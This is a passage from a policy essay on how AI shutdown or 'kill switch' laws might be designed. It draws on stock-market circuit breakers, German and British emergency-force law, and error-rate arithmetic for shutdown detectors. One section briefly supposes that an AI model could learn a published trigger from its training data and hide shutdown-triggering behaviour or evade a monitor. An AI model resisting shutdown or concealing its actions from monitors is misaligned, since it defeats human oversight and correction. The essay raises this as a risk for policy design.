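The dignity ground does not protect software, because it concerns the deliberate killing of people and deleting a model's weights kills nobody. A shutdown could still kill people who depend on an AI system, such as a patient whose ventilator stops. That patient is in much the same position as someone hit by falling wreckage, because the death is a side effect and not the means of stopping the danger. The risk from wreckage did not make section 14(3) invalid, but the court required whoever gave the order to take the people below into account each time. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor Sobel's clause contains such a requirement.

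The pilots' point about haste also applies to AI. An official can wait for the facts and act too late, or act on a suspicion that proves wrong, as may have happened with Fable 5. But an official can restore a suspended model, so the German evidence is a much stronger argument against deleting weights in an emergency than against suspending access, at least where the people affected have a fallback.

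A warning also helps officials establish the facts, since a hijacker who means no harm can respond by landing. An AI company could respond by opening its logs, if officials gave it time. A shutdown law could easily copy the Act's sequence of checking, warning and diverting before attacking, with an exception for systems already doing serious damage.

The requirement of a cabinet decision comes from the wording of the Basic Law, so it does not bind other countries, but they could face the same practical difficulty. If a law gives an urgent decision to a body that cannot meet in time, officials must either let the danger continue or break the law, as Jung said he would. For an AI shutdown, legislators could let one official order a short suspension and require a larger body to approve anything longer or irreversible.

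## Stock-market circuit breakers as published automatic shutdown rules

American stock exchanges automatically stop trading when share prices fall far enough, without a decision that day by a minister, cabinet or judge. The rules for these halts, called market-wide circuit breakers, have been public since 1988. They halted the whole market on only five days in their first 34 years, but regulators and economists have studied those days in far more detail than anyone has studied the shutdown of an AI model.

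The breakers were a response to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force thought it far better to plan a halt in advance than to wait for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as quoted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

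### Three thresholds and one trading day

The trigger is a fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, from the previous day's close. The last column of this table gives the thresholds that People's Pundit Daily (2020) published for 12 March 2020.

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. | Threshold on 12 March 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7% (Level 1) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues | 2,549.48 |
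| 13% (Level 2) | 15-minute halt | Trading continues | 2,385.00 |
| 20% (Level 3) | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day | 2,193.10 |

Levels 1 and 2 can each halt trading only once a day. They stop applying at 3:25 p.m. so that the market can close in an orderly way at 4 p.m. After a 15-minute halt, each stock's main exchange holds an auction to find a new price, so stocks reopen one by one.

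The 7% threshold for 12 March was 2,549.48, which implies that the index had closed at about 2,741.38 the day before. Health authorities had just declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Trading opened at 9:30 a.m., and the index crossed the threshold at 9:35:44. The central data system that tracks the index every second sent out an alert, and the exchanges halted more than 9,000 securities. Reopening auctions began at 9:50:44. Prices recovered a little and then fell again, and at its lowest the index was down 9.58%, at about 2,479. That was about 94 points above the Level 2 threshold, and Level 1 could not trigger a second halt that day, so trading continued until the close. A fall to 2,385 at 3:20 p.m. would have caused another 15-minute halt, but by 3:30 p.m. only a fall to 2,193.10 would have stopped trading.

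Even this system was not fully automatic in March 2020. Staff at the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures (contracts on the index's future value) halted trading by hand after hearing about the stock-market halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and around 4,400 contracts were traded in those minutes. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 trades that came too late.

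### Exchanges write the rule and a regulator approves it

The 7% threshold is an exchange rule that Congress has never voted on. Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, an exchange drafts its own rules and files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment, then approves or rejects it.

The current thresholds date from 2012, but they were officially a pilot for ten years. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) describes how they became permanent. The New York Stock Exchange filed its proposal on 2 July 2021 and the SEC published it on 22 July. In September the SEC opened formal proceedings because the exchange had neither proposed any continuing assessment of the breakers nor promised to take part in tests itself. The exchange added both in February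 2022. The SEC approved the rule on 16 March, two days before the pilot would have expired.

Nobody submitted a comment, but an objection from the SEC improved the rule. This suggests that publishing a rule does not guarantee public interest, even when the rule can close the American stock market. Still, anyone can read the SEC's objection and the exchange's response. Exchanges file even small changes, such as the proposal in MIAX's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2026) to move the circuit-breaker text to a new rule number.

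In the terms used for AI, this is a public rule without prior parliamentary scrutiny. The legislature set the procedure, the industry proposed the trigger and an agency had to approve it. None of the American AI bills works quite like this, though a regulator could use the same procedure to approve technical standards for a shutdown switch.

### Revisions from 1988 to 2012

The first circuit breakers were triggered by point declines in the Dow rather than percentage declines. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 stopped it for two. In 1988 those were declines of about 12% and 19%, but share prices rose so much that by July 1996 they were only 4.5% and 7%. That year the SEC approved shorter halts, and in early 1997 it approved new triggers of 350 and 550 points.

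The new trigger levels were still too low. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 350 points, or 4.54%, and trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. It resumed at 3:06, the index kept falling, and at 3:30 the second breaker closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen that far in percentage terms on 11 earlier days since 1945, and they found little sign that the market was running out of buyers. The prevailing view was that the two triggers were also too close together, which may have encouraged people to sell after the first halt.

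In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high for the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 to trigger them, when the Dow dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes. The 2012 revision lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20%, replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500, and required the triggers to be recalculated every day.

It took four sets of thresholds to reach the present one, and two crises exposed faults that nobody had corrected beforehand. Fixed sums in AI laws, such as the $100 million of computing power in the AI Kill Switch Act, could drift as the Dow triggers did, although that bill requires annual updates.

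### What the March 2020 review could establish

Trading stopped under the 2012 thresholds for the first time on 9 March 2020, and again on 12, 16 and 18 March. On the 16th, the index was down more than 7% one second after the market opened.

The SEC then asked the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body for a study. They formed the MWCB Working Group, with advisers from six financial firms, including BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. The group concluded that the mechanism had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended keeping the thresholds. After 9 March, several members of an earlier task force had doubted that halts so soon after the opening made sense, but they changed their minds as traders became familiar with the procedure.

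The exchanges were reviewing their own rule, so the regulator's response is more informative. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and did not appear to have harmed the market, but it found inconclusive evidence that they had calmed prices. Three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with what followed. Prices also tend to swing most in the morning and settle later, with or without a halt. Some stocks became more volatile after trading resumed.

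The permanent rule requires the exchanges to send the SEC a report within six months of any halt and to review every market fall of more than 5%, even if it doesn't trigger a breaker. Large trading firms must take part in a test each year.

### China's four days

China's securities regulator announced its own circuit breakers after the country's main share index, the CSI 300, lost 45% in the summer of 2015. It consulted the public for two weeks in September and published the final rule in December. A 5% move in the index in either direction would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would end trading for the day.

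The rule took effect on 1 January 2016. According to Jian, Zhu and colleagues' *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, the index was down 5% at 1:12 p.m. on Monday 4 January, the first trading day. After the halt, its loss reached 7% in less than seven minutes, and the market closed at 1:33. On Thursday the index was down 5% at 9:42 a.m. and 7% at 9:58, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the breakers from Friday. The market had lost more than 10% of its value in four trading days.

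Publication and consultation did not prevent this. The Chinese thresholds were two percentage points apart, although the Americans had decided in 1998 that triggers less than three points apart were a mistake. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, argues the thresholds were also too tight for a market whose prices normally swing more than American prices do.

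### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Investors cannot sell during a trading halt. If they expect one, they may sell early, which pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that breakers could increase price swings in this way, because traders bring forward sales they would have preferred to spread out.

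*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a breaker. In the model, investors become less willing to hold shares as a halt approaches because they will be unable to react to news while the market is closed, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers. As the threshold nears, prices therefore swing more, large falls become more likely than large rises, and the chance of a halt rises increasingly fast.

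They tested this on transactions in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring at each moment how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, returns skewed further towards losses, and trading volume increased. These results match the model, but it is hard to rule out that bad news both pushed the market towards its threshold and made it volatile.

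The Chinese episode offers a better comparison. Jian and colleagues looked for jumps in futures prices, meaning sudden moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain. They compared 2,700 one-minute intervals from the last ten trading days before the breakers with 624 from the four days the breakers were in force. Jumps occurred in 0.48% of the earlier intervals and 1.60% of the later ones, and the average jump grew from 0.08% to 0.21%. With the breakers in force, a jump also became more likely as the index approached the 5% trigger. Jian and colleagues found no such pattern in a control period without breakers, when the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt.

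Their other results are less favourable to the magnet theory. Neither the probability of a further fall nor ordinary volatility rose near the trigger, contrary to what Chen and colleagues found in America. The main result is also based on only ten jumps in the CSI 300 futures during the four days.

Studies of the March 2020 trading halts disagree. *Circuit breakers and market quality* reports that American traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, rather than rush to trade. However, the paper is hosted on the website of the World Federation of Exchanges, which represents the exchanges that run the breakers. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries that month. It found that price moves accelerated as prices neared the limits, as the theory predicts, but that trading volume fell in most cases.

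The working group also rejected the magnet effect, because the index fell further after each 7% halt and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This is a weak argument about the 7% trigger, since the theory concerns what happens before a halt. It is better evidence about the 13% trigger, because the index fell 12.18% on 16 March without reaching it.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the March 2020 halts ended, but that the halts also brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied a different kind of breaker, which halts S&P 500 futures after a sudden move. When economic news set one off, prices mostly overshot the level the news justified. They conclude that regulators must weigh the appeal of simple, transparent rules against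 these distortions.

A published threshold probably changes behaviour near it, but the evidence does not suggest that the American thresholds have made crashes worse. The risk seems greatest when a trigger is set close enough for ordinary trading to reach it.

A secret threshold would probably not solve the problem. Investors who knew only that a halt was possible might start selling on any bad day, because they could not tell how close it was. Exchanges would also find it hard to rehearse a halt with hundreds of firms while hiding what triggers it. Chen advises setting the threshold in proportion to normal price swings and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down. He saw no obvious signs of that in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. But deciding whether trading has broken down takes judgement, so a rule that depends on it would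 be harder to automate and predict.

### What an AI trigger would lack

A mistaken trading halt stops investors from trading for 15 minutes, or at worst for the rest of the day, and they still own their shares afterwards. The SEC could therefore make the breakers permanent without proof that they calm markets. An AI shutdown can permanently harm people who depend on the system, and a trading halt involves nothing equivalent to deleting the weights. An automatic trigger backed by so little evidence would be much harder to defend for an irreversible intervention.

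Markets also have a trigger that everyone can measure. The company behind the S&P 500 calculates the index independently in three data centres, and any investor can see how close it is to a 7% fall. Even so, the working group worried about relying on one company's calculation and asked for an independent backup. Among the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act, only deaths and economic damage can be counted, and only after the harm has happened. Deciding whether a system has hidden a capability or pursued a goal of its own requires interpretation, often of evidence that only its developer holds. A score on a safety test would be more precise, but a developer may be able to keep its model just below a published limit.

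The magnet effect may be weaker for AI. Selling shares pushes the index closer to the trigger, whereas customers who hurry to finish their work before a suspension do not make the model more dangerous. A developer might still rush to release a model before it reached a threshold, which would be worse than a rush to sell shares if the model was dangerous.

Market-wide halts are too rare to provide much experience on their own, and *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) calls circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied". Researchers can also study near misses, because prices are recorded every second, including on days when the market approaches a threshold and turns back. Individual stocks have automatic pauses too, of which there were 101 on 9 and 12 March 2020 combined. AI has no comparable public record of near misses. Regulators could start one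 by copying the 5% rule, requiring developers to report and review incidents that came close to triggering a shutdown.

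## The arguments for and against prior parliamentary scrutiny

Congress has never voted on the thresholds for halting the stock market, and this does little harm, because a mistaken halt costs investors a day of trading at most. The shutdown or deletion of an AI system can do far more damage. The case for making an elected legislature debate and approve the rule before anyone can use it rests on four premises:

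1. Nobody can put an irreversible intervention right afterwards, so control over it has to come beforehand.
2. Whoever writes the rule for a pre-authorised intervention makes most of the decision, and has time to deliberate.
3. A trigger determines who will bear which risks, and that is a choice for elected representatives.
4. People should be able to know the rules they live under.

Irreversibility alone shows only that someone should check the rule in advance, and a panel of government lawyers could do that. The argument for involving a legislature depends on the claim about risk, and the argument that it should not approve the rule in private depends on the claim about publicity.

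### Two irreparable mistakes

On 21 August 2015 a Royal Air Force drone fired a missile at a vehicle near Raqqa, in Syria. It killed three men, including Reyaad Khan, a 21-year-old from Cardiff whom the British government suspected of directing terrorist attacks on Britain. Senior ministers had agreed in advance that the military should act if the right opportunity arose, and the defence secretary then authorised the operation, according to *The Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2016), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. If the intelligence about Khan had been wrong, a later inquiry could not have undone his death.

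But failing to act can be irreversible too. In his evidence to the same committee, *The UK Government's policy on the use of drones for targeted killing* (2015), the philosopher and former Royal Marines officer Thomas Simpson warns that a strict rule against striking terrorists outside a war would cause governments to miss chances to stop them. The likely result, he argues, is civilian deaths in Britain and other Western countries. The committee partly agrees, accepting in its report that the European Convention on Human Rights may require the government to use lethal force if a terrorist attack is imminent and there is no other way to prevent it. Officials who left a dangerous AI agent running inside a power grid could likewise miss a chance to prevent irreversible harm.

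This objection is correct, so irreversibility cannot justify a general bias against intervening, though it can still justify deciding in advance which mistake to risk more readily. A legislature could debate that question for months and then authorise an official to act within minutes.

The premise also applies to fewer AI shutdowns than it first seems to. If users have a working fallback and the model's weights are safe, a court can end a mistaken suspension with little lasting damage. Prior control matters most when an official wants to delete the weights or stop a system that keeps people alive. Even then, officials can misapply a good rule that the legislature has approved. No legislature could have judged the intelligence about Khan in advance, so a rule for irreversible acts should also require a second person to check the facts first.

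### When there is no time for a debate

A minister cannot wait for a parliamentary debate during an attack, but if the minister is acting on a rule made two years earlier, Parliament could have debated it then. Holmes's *In Case of Emergency* (2009) observes that every manual on emergency preparedness relies on rules worked out beforehand. Airlines tell parents to put on their own oxygen masks before helping their children, because a frightened parent would probably do the opposite.

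The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a better argument for leaving emergencies to the executive. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that the executive has more information than courts and legislatures and can act faster, so judges should defer to it when it trades liberty for security. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010) they add that legislators cannot foresee the next crisis, so they act too late or hand over very broad powers, and that voters and public opinion constrain presidents more than statutes do.

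Recent attempts to legislate for AI partly support the arguments against prior parliamentary scrutiny. The AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing may put the attack on Hugging Face outside its scope, and the next incident could fit the text even worse.

However, an agency that has written an internal trigger cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen the situation. If its staff understood the danger well enough to write the trigger, legislators could have debated it. Posner and Vermeule therefore make a good case for keeping a reserve power for surprises, but that case does little to justify hiding existing plans.

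Public opinion can restrain the executive only if people find out what it has done. Anthropic made the June order public, and cybersecurity experts protested within days. A British minister who ordered a hospital to stop using an AI service and forbade it to disclose the order would face no such pressure.

### Breaking the law and admitting it

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, would rather have officials break the law in an extreme emergency than stretch it to permit what they do. An official who sees no lawful way to prevent a disaster may act unlawfully, but must admit it and let the public judge. The legislature might pass an act of indemnity, or a jury might refuse to convict. Either might instead decide that the official deserves punishment. Gross thinks this uncertainty makes unlawful action riskier for officials, so they should resort to it less readily.

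This approach has the advantage of leaving ordinary law intact. If export-control law did not cover Fable 5, Lutnick would have done better to say so and defend the order on its merits than to claim a power that later officials could use again. But critics worry that nothing will effectively limit officials who expect forgiveness, and the public is likely to forgive anyone who seems to have prevented a catastrophe.

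Gross's proposal is a poor fit for pre-authorised interventions because it is meant for an official who faces something the law did not provide for. An agency that installs a switch, writes a trigger and trains its staff has had plenty of time to ask for legal authority. The people who carry out its orders also need to know whether those orders are lawful. Germany's defence minister could announce that he would order a shootdown the Constitutional Court had ruled out, but the pilot would have shared the risk of prosecution. The Joint Committee had the same worry about British drone crews and intelligence staff, who might face murder charges if ministers were wrong about the law.

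Gross relies on officials hesitating because the public may not forgive what they do. An automatic shutdown removes that deterrent, since no person makes the decision at the time and the official who set the trigger may have left the job years earlier.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (2004), by the constitutional lawyer Bruce Ackerman, proposes an alternative designed for the aftermath of terrorist attacks. The president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless a majority in Congress extended them for two months. A second two-month extension would need 60% of the votes, a third 70%, and every later one 80%. Eventually a minority of just over a fifth could end the emergency by voting against an extension.

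This would work well for suspending a model. Officials could act at once, but they would soon have to persuade legislators that the danger had not passed. The June restrictions lasted nineteen days, so Commerce would have needed a vote before they ended. But rising majorities are no help if officials delete the weights on the first day, because nothing is left to save when legislators vote. Legislators therefore have to vote in advance on the rule for deletion.

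Voting after the event also depends on the parliamentary calendar. *Puberty blockers legislation* (England, 2024) describes an emergency order that Britain's health secretary made on 29 May 2024, the day before Parliament dissolved for an election. The order restricted private supplies of puberty blockers to under-18s. Either House could annul it within 40 days, but the count excluded the dissolution and the long recesses, so the deadline fell on 12 October. The order could last only three months and would expire on 2 September, the day both Houses returned from their summer break. The High Court ruled on the order's legality before MPs had considered it.

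The Hansard Society, the parliamentary research body where England works, has proposed a stricter procedure under which an urgent order would expire unless both Houses debated and approved it within 14 days. Parliament would return from recess if necessary. An AI shutdown law that relied on a later vote would need something similar. The 28-day limit on urgent regulations in Britain's cyber security bill has the same flaw as the puberty-blocker procedure, because it also stops running during long parliamentary breaks.

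### Nine false alarms in ten

Setting a trigger takes more than engineering judgement. Because no detector is perfect, whoever sets one has to weigh the risk of missing real emergencies against the risk of shutting systems down unnecessarily.

Suppose that a real emergency happens once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. A detector catches 95% of real emergencies, and on an ordinary day it has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm. Over 10,000 days the expected numbers are:

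- **Correct shutdowns:** 1 × 0.95 = 0.95
- **False alarms:** 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- **Share of shutdowns that are false alarms:** 10 ÷ 10.95 ≈ 91%

Ordinary days far outnumber emergencies, so about nine in ten shutdowns are mistakes, even though the detector is right on 99.9% of ordinary days. For half of the shutdowns to be correct, the detector would have to raise a false alarm no more than once in about 10,500 ordinary days. A rule covering fifty systems, each with a detector like the original one, would cause about eighteen false shutdowns a year.

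The table compares that detector with two alternatives. The first is a more cautious detector, which catches only 70% of emergencies but raises a false alarm on just 0.01% of ordinary days. The second keeps the sensitive detector but has a person review each alarm. The reviewer rejects nine in ten false alarms and, by mistake, one in ten real ones.

| Design | Emergencies missed in 10,000 days | False shutdowns in 10,000 days | Share of shutdowns that are false |
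| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive and automatic | 0.05 | 10 | 91% |
| Cautious and automatic | 0.30 | 1 | 59% |
| Sensitive, with a human review | 0.145 | 1 | 54% |

With these numbers, human review misses fewer emergencies than the cautious detector for the same number of false shutdowns. This advantage depends on the reviewer having information the detector lacks and enough time to use it. German pilots doubted that a minister would have either during a hijacking.

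The choice between the two automatic designs is a matter of values. The more sensitive design causes nine more false shutdowns and misses 0.25 fewer emergencies, so it does less harm overall only if a missed emergency is more than 36 times as bad as a false shutdown. For example, if each false shutdown killed two patients who depended on the system, the more sensitive design would save lives on balance only if stopping an emergency in time saved more than 72 people.

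False shutdowns mostly hurt people who rely on the AI system, such as hospital patients, whereas a missed emergency might hurt anyone connected to the power grid. An engineer can estimate the error rates but has no special authority to decide how many patients to put at risk to protect everyone else. This is the best reason for involving a legislature, and it applies even if every expert agrees about the detector.

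Nobody knows the error rates for AI shutdowns. Emergencies are too rare to show how many a detector would catch, though developers could stage tests. False alarms are easier to study because a regulator could connect a detector to 100 systems for 100 days without letting it switch anything off. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of systems each day, it would raise about ten false alarms, enough to give legislators a rough estimate of the rate.

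### Can legislators do the job?

*The Inscrutable Code* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) examines the British government's use of software to make or inform decisions about tenants, prisoners and others. It counts at least 55 such systems and concludes that Parliament and the courts seem outmoded as ways to scrutinise them. An AI shutdown trigger that a government ran automatically would be another system of this kind.

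One proposal is for compulsory impact assessments before the government uses or buys a system, and for audits to inform the courts. An assessment would suit a shutdown trigger well. Legislators would need the detector's estimated error rates, a list of the services that a false alarm would interrupt, and some idea of how long those services could manage without the AI system, but they would not need to understand the detector's code. They deal with comparable evidence when they debate medicines or speed limits.

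Legislators could still approve a bad rule. China's securities regulator consulted the public on its stock-market circuit breakers and had to suspend them after four trading days. Debate gives outsiders a chance to point out a mistake, but it only helps if someone notices the mistake and the rule's drafters listen.

A busy legislature will probably leave much of an AI shutdown rule to ministers to write as delegated legislation, and British experience suggests that it will then pay little attention to the result. *Delivery vs deliberation* (Garner, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that Parliament very rarely rejects delegated legislation and usually cannot amend it. Under the "negative" procedure, a rule becomes law without a vote unless either House objects. The "affirmative" procedure requires both Houses to approve the rule, but they almost always do.

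Some bills contain little except powers for ministers to fill in the details later. Garner and colleagues describe the Retained EU Law Act 2023 as an extreme example. The government's original plan set a fixed date for repealing most of the EU law that Britain had kept after Brexit. This deadline created an artificial emergency, which helped ministers justify wide powers to rewrite the law. They abandoned the mass repeal at a late stage but kept the powers.

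The study comes from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, and concentrates on two controversial Acts of a Conservative government, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of what usually happens. It also cites a 2023 poll in which 77% of respondents leaned towards the view that Parliament should always have to consider and approve changes in the law. Fewer might agree if asked about an emergency.

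Weak scrutiny could make things worse, because if MPs approve a shutdown rule without reading it closely, ministers can answer any later complaint by pointing out that Parliament agreed to it. This strengthens the case for Sobel's choice to define an emergency in the statute itself, where legislators can amend the definition.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

In *The Morality of Law* (1964) the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller lists eight ways in which a ruler can fail to make law at all. One is to keep the rules from the people who must follow them. Fuller knew that few citizens read statutes, but he thought publication still mattered, partly because those who do read them can criticise them and partly because otherwise nobody can check whether officials follow their own rules.

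His argument applies most directly to AI companies, which need to know what they must do to keep their models running. A hospital has no duty to obey a shutdown trigger, but if its managers knew that a model might go offline without warning, they would have a good reason to keep paper records and practise using them.

Christopher Kutz's *Secret Law and the Value of Publicity* (2009), written after the disclosure of secret American legal memoranda on interrogation, extends the argument to people whom a rule may never affect. Kutz argues that secret law damages citizens' relationship with their state because they cannot know what it stands for or what it permits in their name. This damage matters less for a shutdown that inconveniences a few customers than for one that might kill people.

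One objection is that an attacker could exploit a published trigger, either by staying just below it or by setting it off deliberately. A criminal who wanted to disable a hospital's AI system might only need to make it look compromised for the government to switch it off. An AI system might exploit a trigger too. Developers train models on public text, so a published trigger could easily end up in the training data, and a model that resisted shutdown could then hide the behaviour that would set it off.

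How serious this is depends on what the government publishes. A description of how a monitor works could help a model evade it far more than a legal definition would. For example, a model could learn from the AI Kill Switch Act that concealing its actions from a monitor counts as an incident, but it would not learn how the monitor works.

Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) explains why a legal system might give the public and officials different rules. Conduct rules govern how the public behaves, and decision rules govern how officials respond. Dan-Cohen imagines the two groups in separate soundproof rooms, which he calls acoustic separation. The public hears that crime is forbidden, while judges hear that they should excuse someone who committed a crime under duress, such as a threat of death. If the public could hear this too, some people might give in to threats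 too easily or invent them afterwards. Real societies have only partial separation, because citizens can read law books.

An AI shutdown rule has two audiences. Developers need a conduct rule, such as a duty to keep a working switch, and officials need a decision rule about when to order its use. Hiding a decision rule that excuses people is easier to justify than hiding one that lets the state harm them. A defendant who learns of the duress defence only at trial can still benefit from it, but a patient whose hospital loses its AI system under a secret rule has had no chance to prepare.

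The company that has to obey the conduct rule would also have to know at least part of the decision rule, because it usually runs the monitors and operates the switch. Its models might see that part too, if they work with the company's internal documents. A secret trigger could then be known to the company and its models but not to hospitals and voters.

### Britain's policy on killing suspected terrorists abroad

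British ministers have kept secret much of the rule they use to decide when to kill suspected terrorists. Under a recent constitutional convention, the government gives the House of Commons a chance to debate military action beforehand, except in an emergency. In September 2014 MPs authorised force against Islamic State in Iraq, but their resolution expressly did not endorse air strikes in Syria. The strike on Khan in Syria followed eleven months later. David Cameron, the prime minister, told MPs about it on their first day back from the summer recess. He relied on the exception for emergencies, called the strike "a new departure", and said he would always be prepared to act against a direct threat from Syria, Libya or anywhere else.

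The Joint Committee noted that Parliament had not debated this change beforehand and that the government had published no policy. Witnesses disagreed about whether that mattered. David Omand, a former head of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, said the policy was clear, because drones came under the same laws and rules of engagement as fast jets. Jennifer Gibson of the campaign group Reprieve replied that Cameron had claimed a much broader power, and that nobody outside government knew whom it covered, who chose the targets or what safeguards existed.

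In its May 2016 report, the committee accepted that the strike on Khan was part of an armed conflict Britain had already joined. It also found that the government was willing to kill suspected terrorists outside any armed conflict as a last resort. It asked ministers to explain publicly how they understood the law, when they took legal advice and from whom, when a minister had to approve an operation, and how they reviewed a decision to kill a particular person.

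The committee's most important question concerned the word "imminent". Under the international law of self-defence, a state can use force to prevent an imminent attack. The committee warned that if ministers read the word loosely enough, they could treat any member of Islamic State anywhere as a target. It compared Britain unfavourably with the United States, which had published the main elements of its policy in 2013, but accepted that some details of the British process might have to stay secret.

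The government took four months to reply. It described many of the committee's questions as "hypothetical" and warned that its answers did not represent its detailed thinking, according to Just Security's *UK Government's Disappointing Dodge on Drones*. The government also avoided saying what law would govern a strike outside an armed conflict by calling that question hypothetical. In a written answer, the Ministry of Defence said the government had no "policy on targeted killing", only a policy of defending the country and its citizens, and that existing law was adequate.

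The government was slightly more forthcoming about imminence. Statewatch's *UK* quotes the government's view that a state may act on evidence of further imminent attacks even without specific evidence of where they will happen. Harriet Harman, who chaired the committee, told The Independent that Parliament was entitled to the legal justification before the government used such force.

Harman was right, because every pre-authorised intervention is hypothetical until someone carries it out. Ministers who refuse hypothetical questions are therefore refusing to discuss the rule at the only time when discussion could prevent a mistake. The ministers had also said they were prepared to take the action they now called hypothetical. Just Security suggests that years of litigation over other military operations may explain their caution. That caution is understandable from a government lawyer's point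 of view, but it does not justify leaving Parliament uninformed.

The government's excuse soon became less convincing. According to Bennett's *Parliamentary scrutiny of counter-terrorism targeted killings*, in January 2017 the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, listed the factors he thought relevant to imminence. They include how immediate and probable an attack is, how much harm it would do, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, and whether the government is likely to have another chance to stop it with less harm to others. This list seems unlikely to help a terrorist hide, so the government could probably have given it to the committee the year before.

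Bennett considers Wright's interpretation very broad, and the strikes have continued with little involvement from Parliament. A British drone killed a man in Syria in October 2021, and the Ministry of Defence announced it eight weeks later. When an MP asked about the legal basis, the defence secretary replied only that the strike was part of the operation against Islamic State. Bennett also says that drones and special forces, which are usually used for such killings, seem to fall outside the convention on consulting the Commons. MPs have also found it difficult to vote against the policy when ministers deny that it exists.

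### What to publish and what to withhold

A government could compromise by publishing who may act, by what standard, and who reviews the action, while keeping operational details secret. DHS could do this with SOP 303, its protocol for cutting off mobile networks.

A British court case supports the idea that officials can separate the legal reasoning behind a policy from the evidence used to apply it. A journalist and the campaign group Rights Watch (UK) asked for the legal advice behind the strike on Khan. In *Corderoy & Anor v The Information Commissioner & Ors* (2017), the Upper Tribunal distinguished three decisions: the policy that strikes were lawful in certain circumstances, the defence secretary's authorisation of the strike on Khan, and the military's choices in carrying it out. The judges found that lawyers could explain the reasoning behind the policy much as a textbook would,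 without revealing the evidence against any particular person.

The tribunal still ruled against the campaigners. It held that the public interest in keeping legal advice confidential outweighed the interest in disclosure, partly because people could debate the legal issues without seeing the advice. The ruling therefore shows that a government can safely publish its standard, but it does not require publication. Legislators who want the standard for AI shutdowns to be public would have to require this in the statute.

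American drone policy shows how a published standard can mislead. The policy required near certainty that no civilians would be hit. But Gibson told the Joint Committee that it left out where the United States considered itself to be at war. She added that a separate, leaked paper had redefined "imminent" so that an attack did not have to be expected in the immediate future. Someone who read only the public document would have misunderstood what it allowed. An AI shutdown law could have the same problem with words such as "catastrophic" or "loss of control", so the government would have to publish its working definitions along with the standard.

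A promised review can also be ineffective. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examined the strike on Khan, but Bennett reports that the government refused it crucial material on the threat he posed, so it could not say how ministers had decided that an attack was imminent. Rights and Security International's *Limited accountability* reports that Cameron also ruled out an examination of two American strikes on British citizens.

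The line between standard and detail is also hard to draw for automatic triggers. A detector's sensitivity looks like an operational detail, and publishing it might help an attacker stay just below the limit. But in the earlier example, changing from the cautious setting to the sensitive one caused nine more false shutdowns in 10,000 days. An agency could make that change without amending the published standard or telling the patients who bore the extra risk.

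Legislators could prevent this by limiting the detector's error rate instead of its setting. A statute might allow no more than one false shutdown per system in ten years, require the agency to report its results against that limit, and let it change the detector in secret. An attacker would learn very little from the limit. The agency would have to return to the legislature if it wanted to expose people to more false shutdowns.

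## How such rules are reviewed and kept accountable

A statutory limit on false shutdowns is useful only if someone outside the agency checks the figures and can act on them. Legislatures have supervised other emergency powers for decades. Their simplest method is to make a power expire unless they vote to keep it.

### A British law that ministers have never used

Ministers can make regulations under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 if an emergency has begun or is about to begin, the regulations are necessary to prevent or limit its effects, and the need is urgent. Emergencies include events that threaten serious damage to human welfare by disrupting energy, communications or health services, so an AI agent's attack on the power grid would probably qualify. The regulations must be proportionate, but they can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including authorise the destruction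 of property without compensation. A minister could presumably use them to make a company delete a model's weights.

In return, Parliament gets unusually strong control. The minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Approved regulations still lapse 30 days after the minister made them, though the minister can then make new ones. The two Houses can also amend the regulations or end them early. If Parliament is in recess, it must return within five days.

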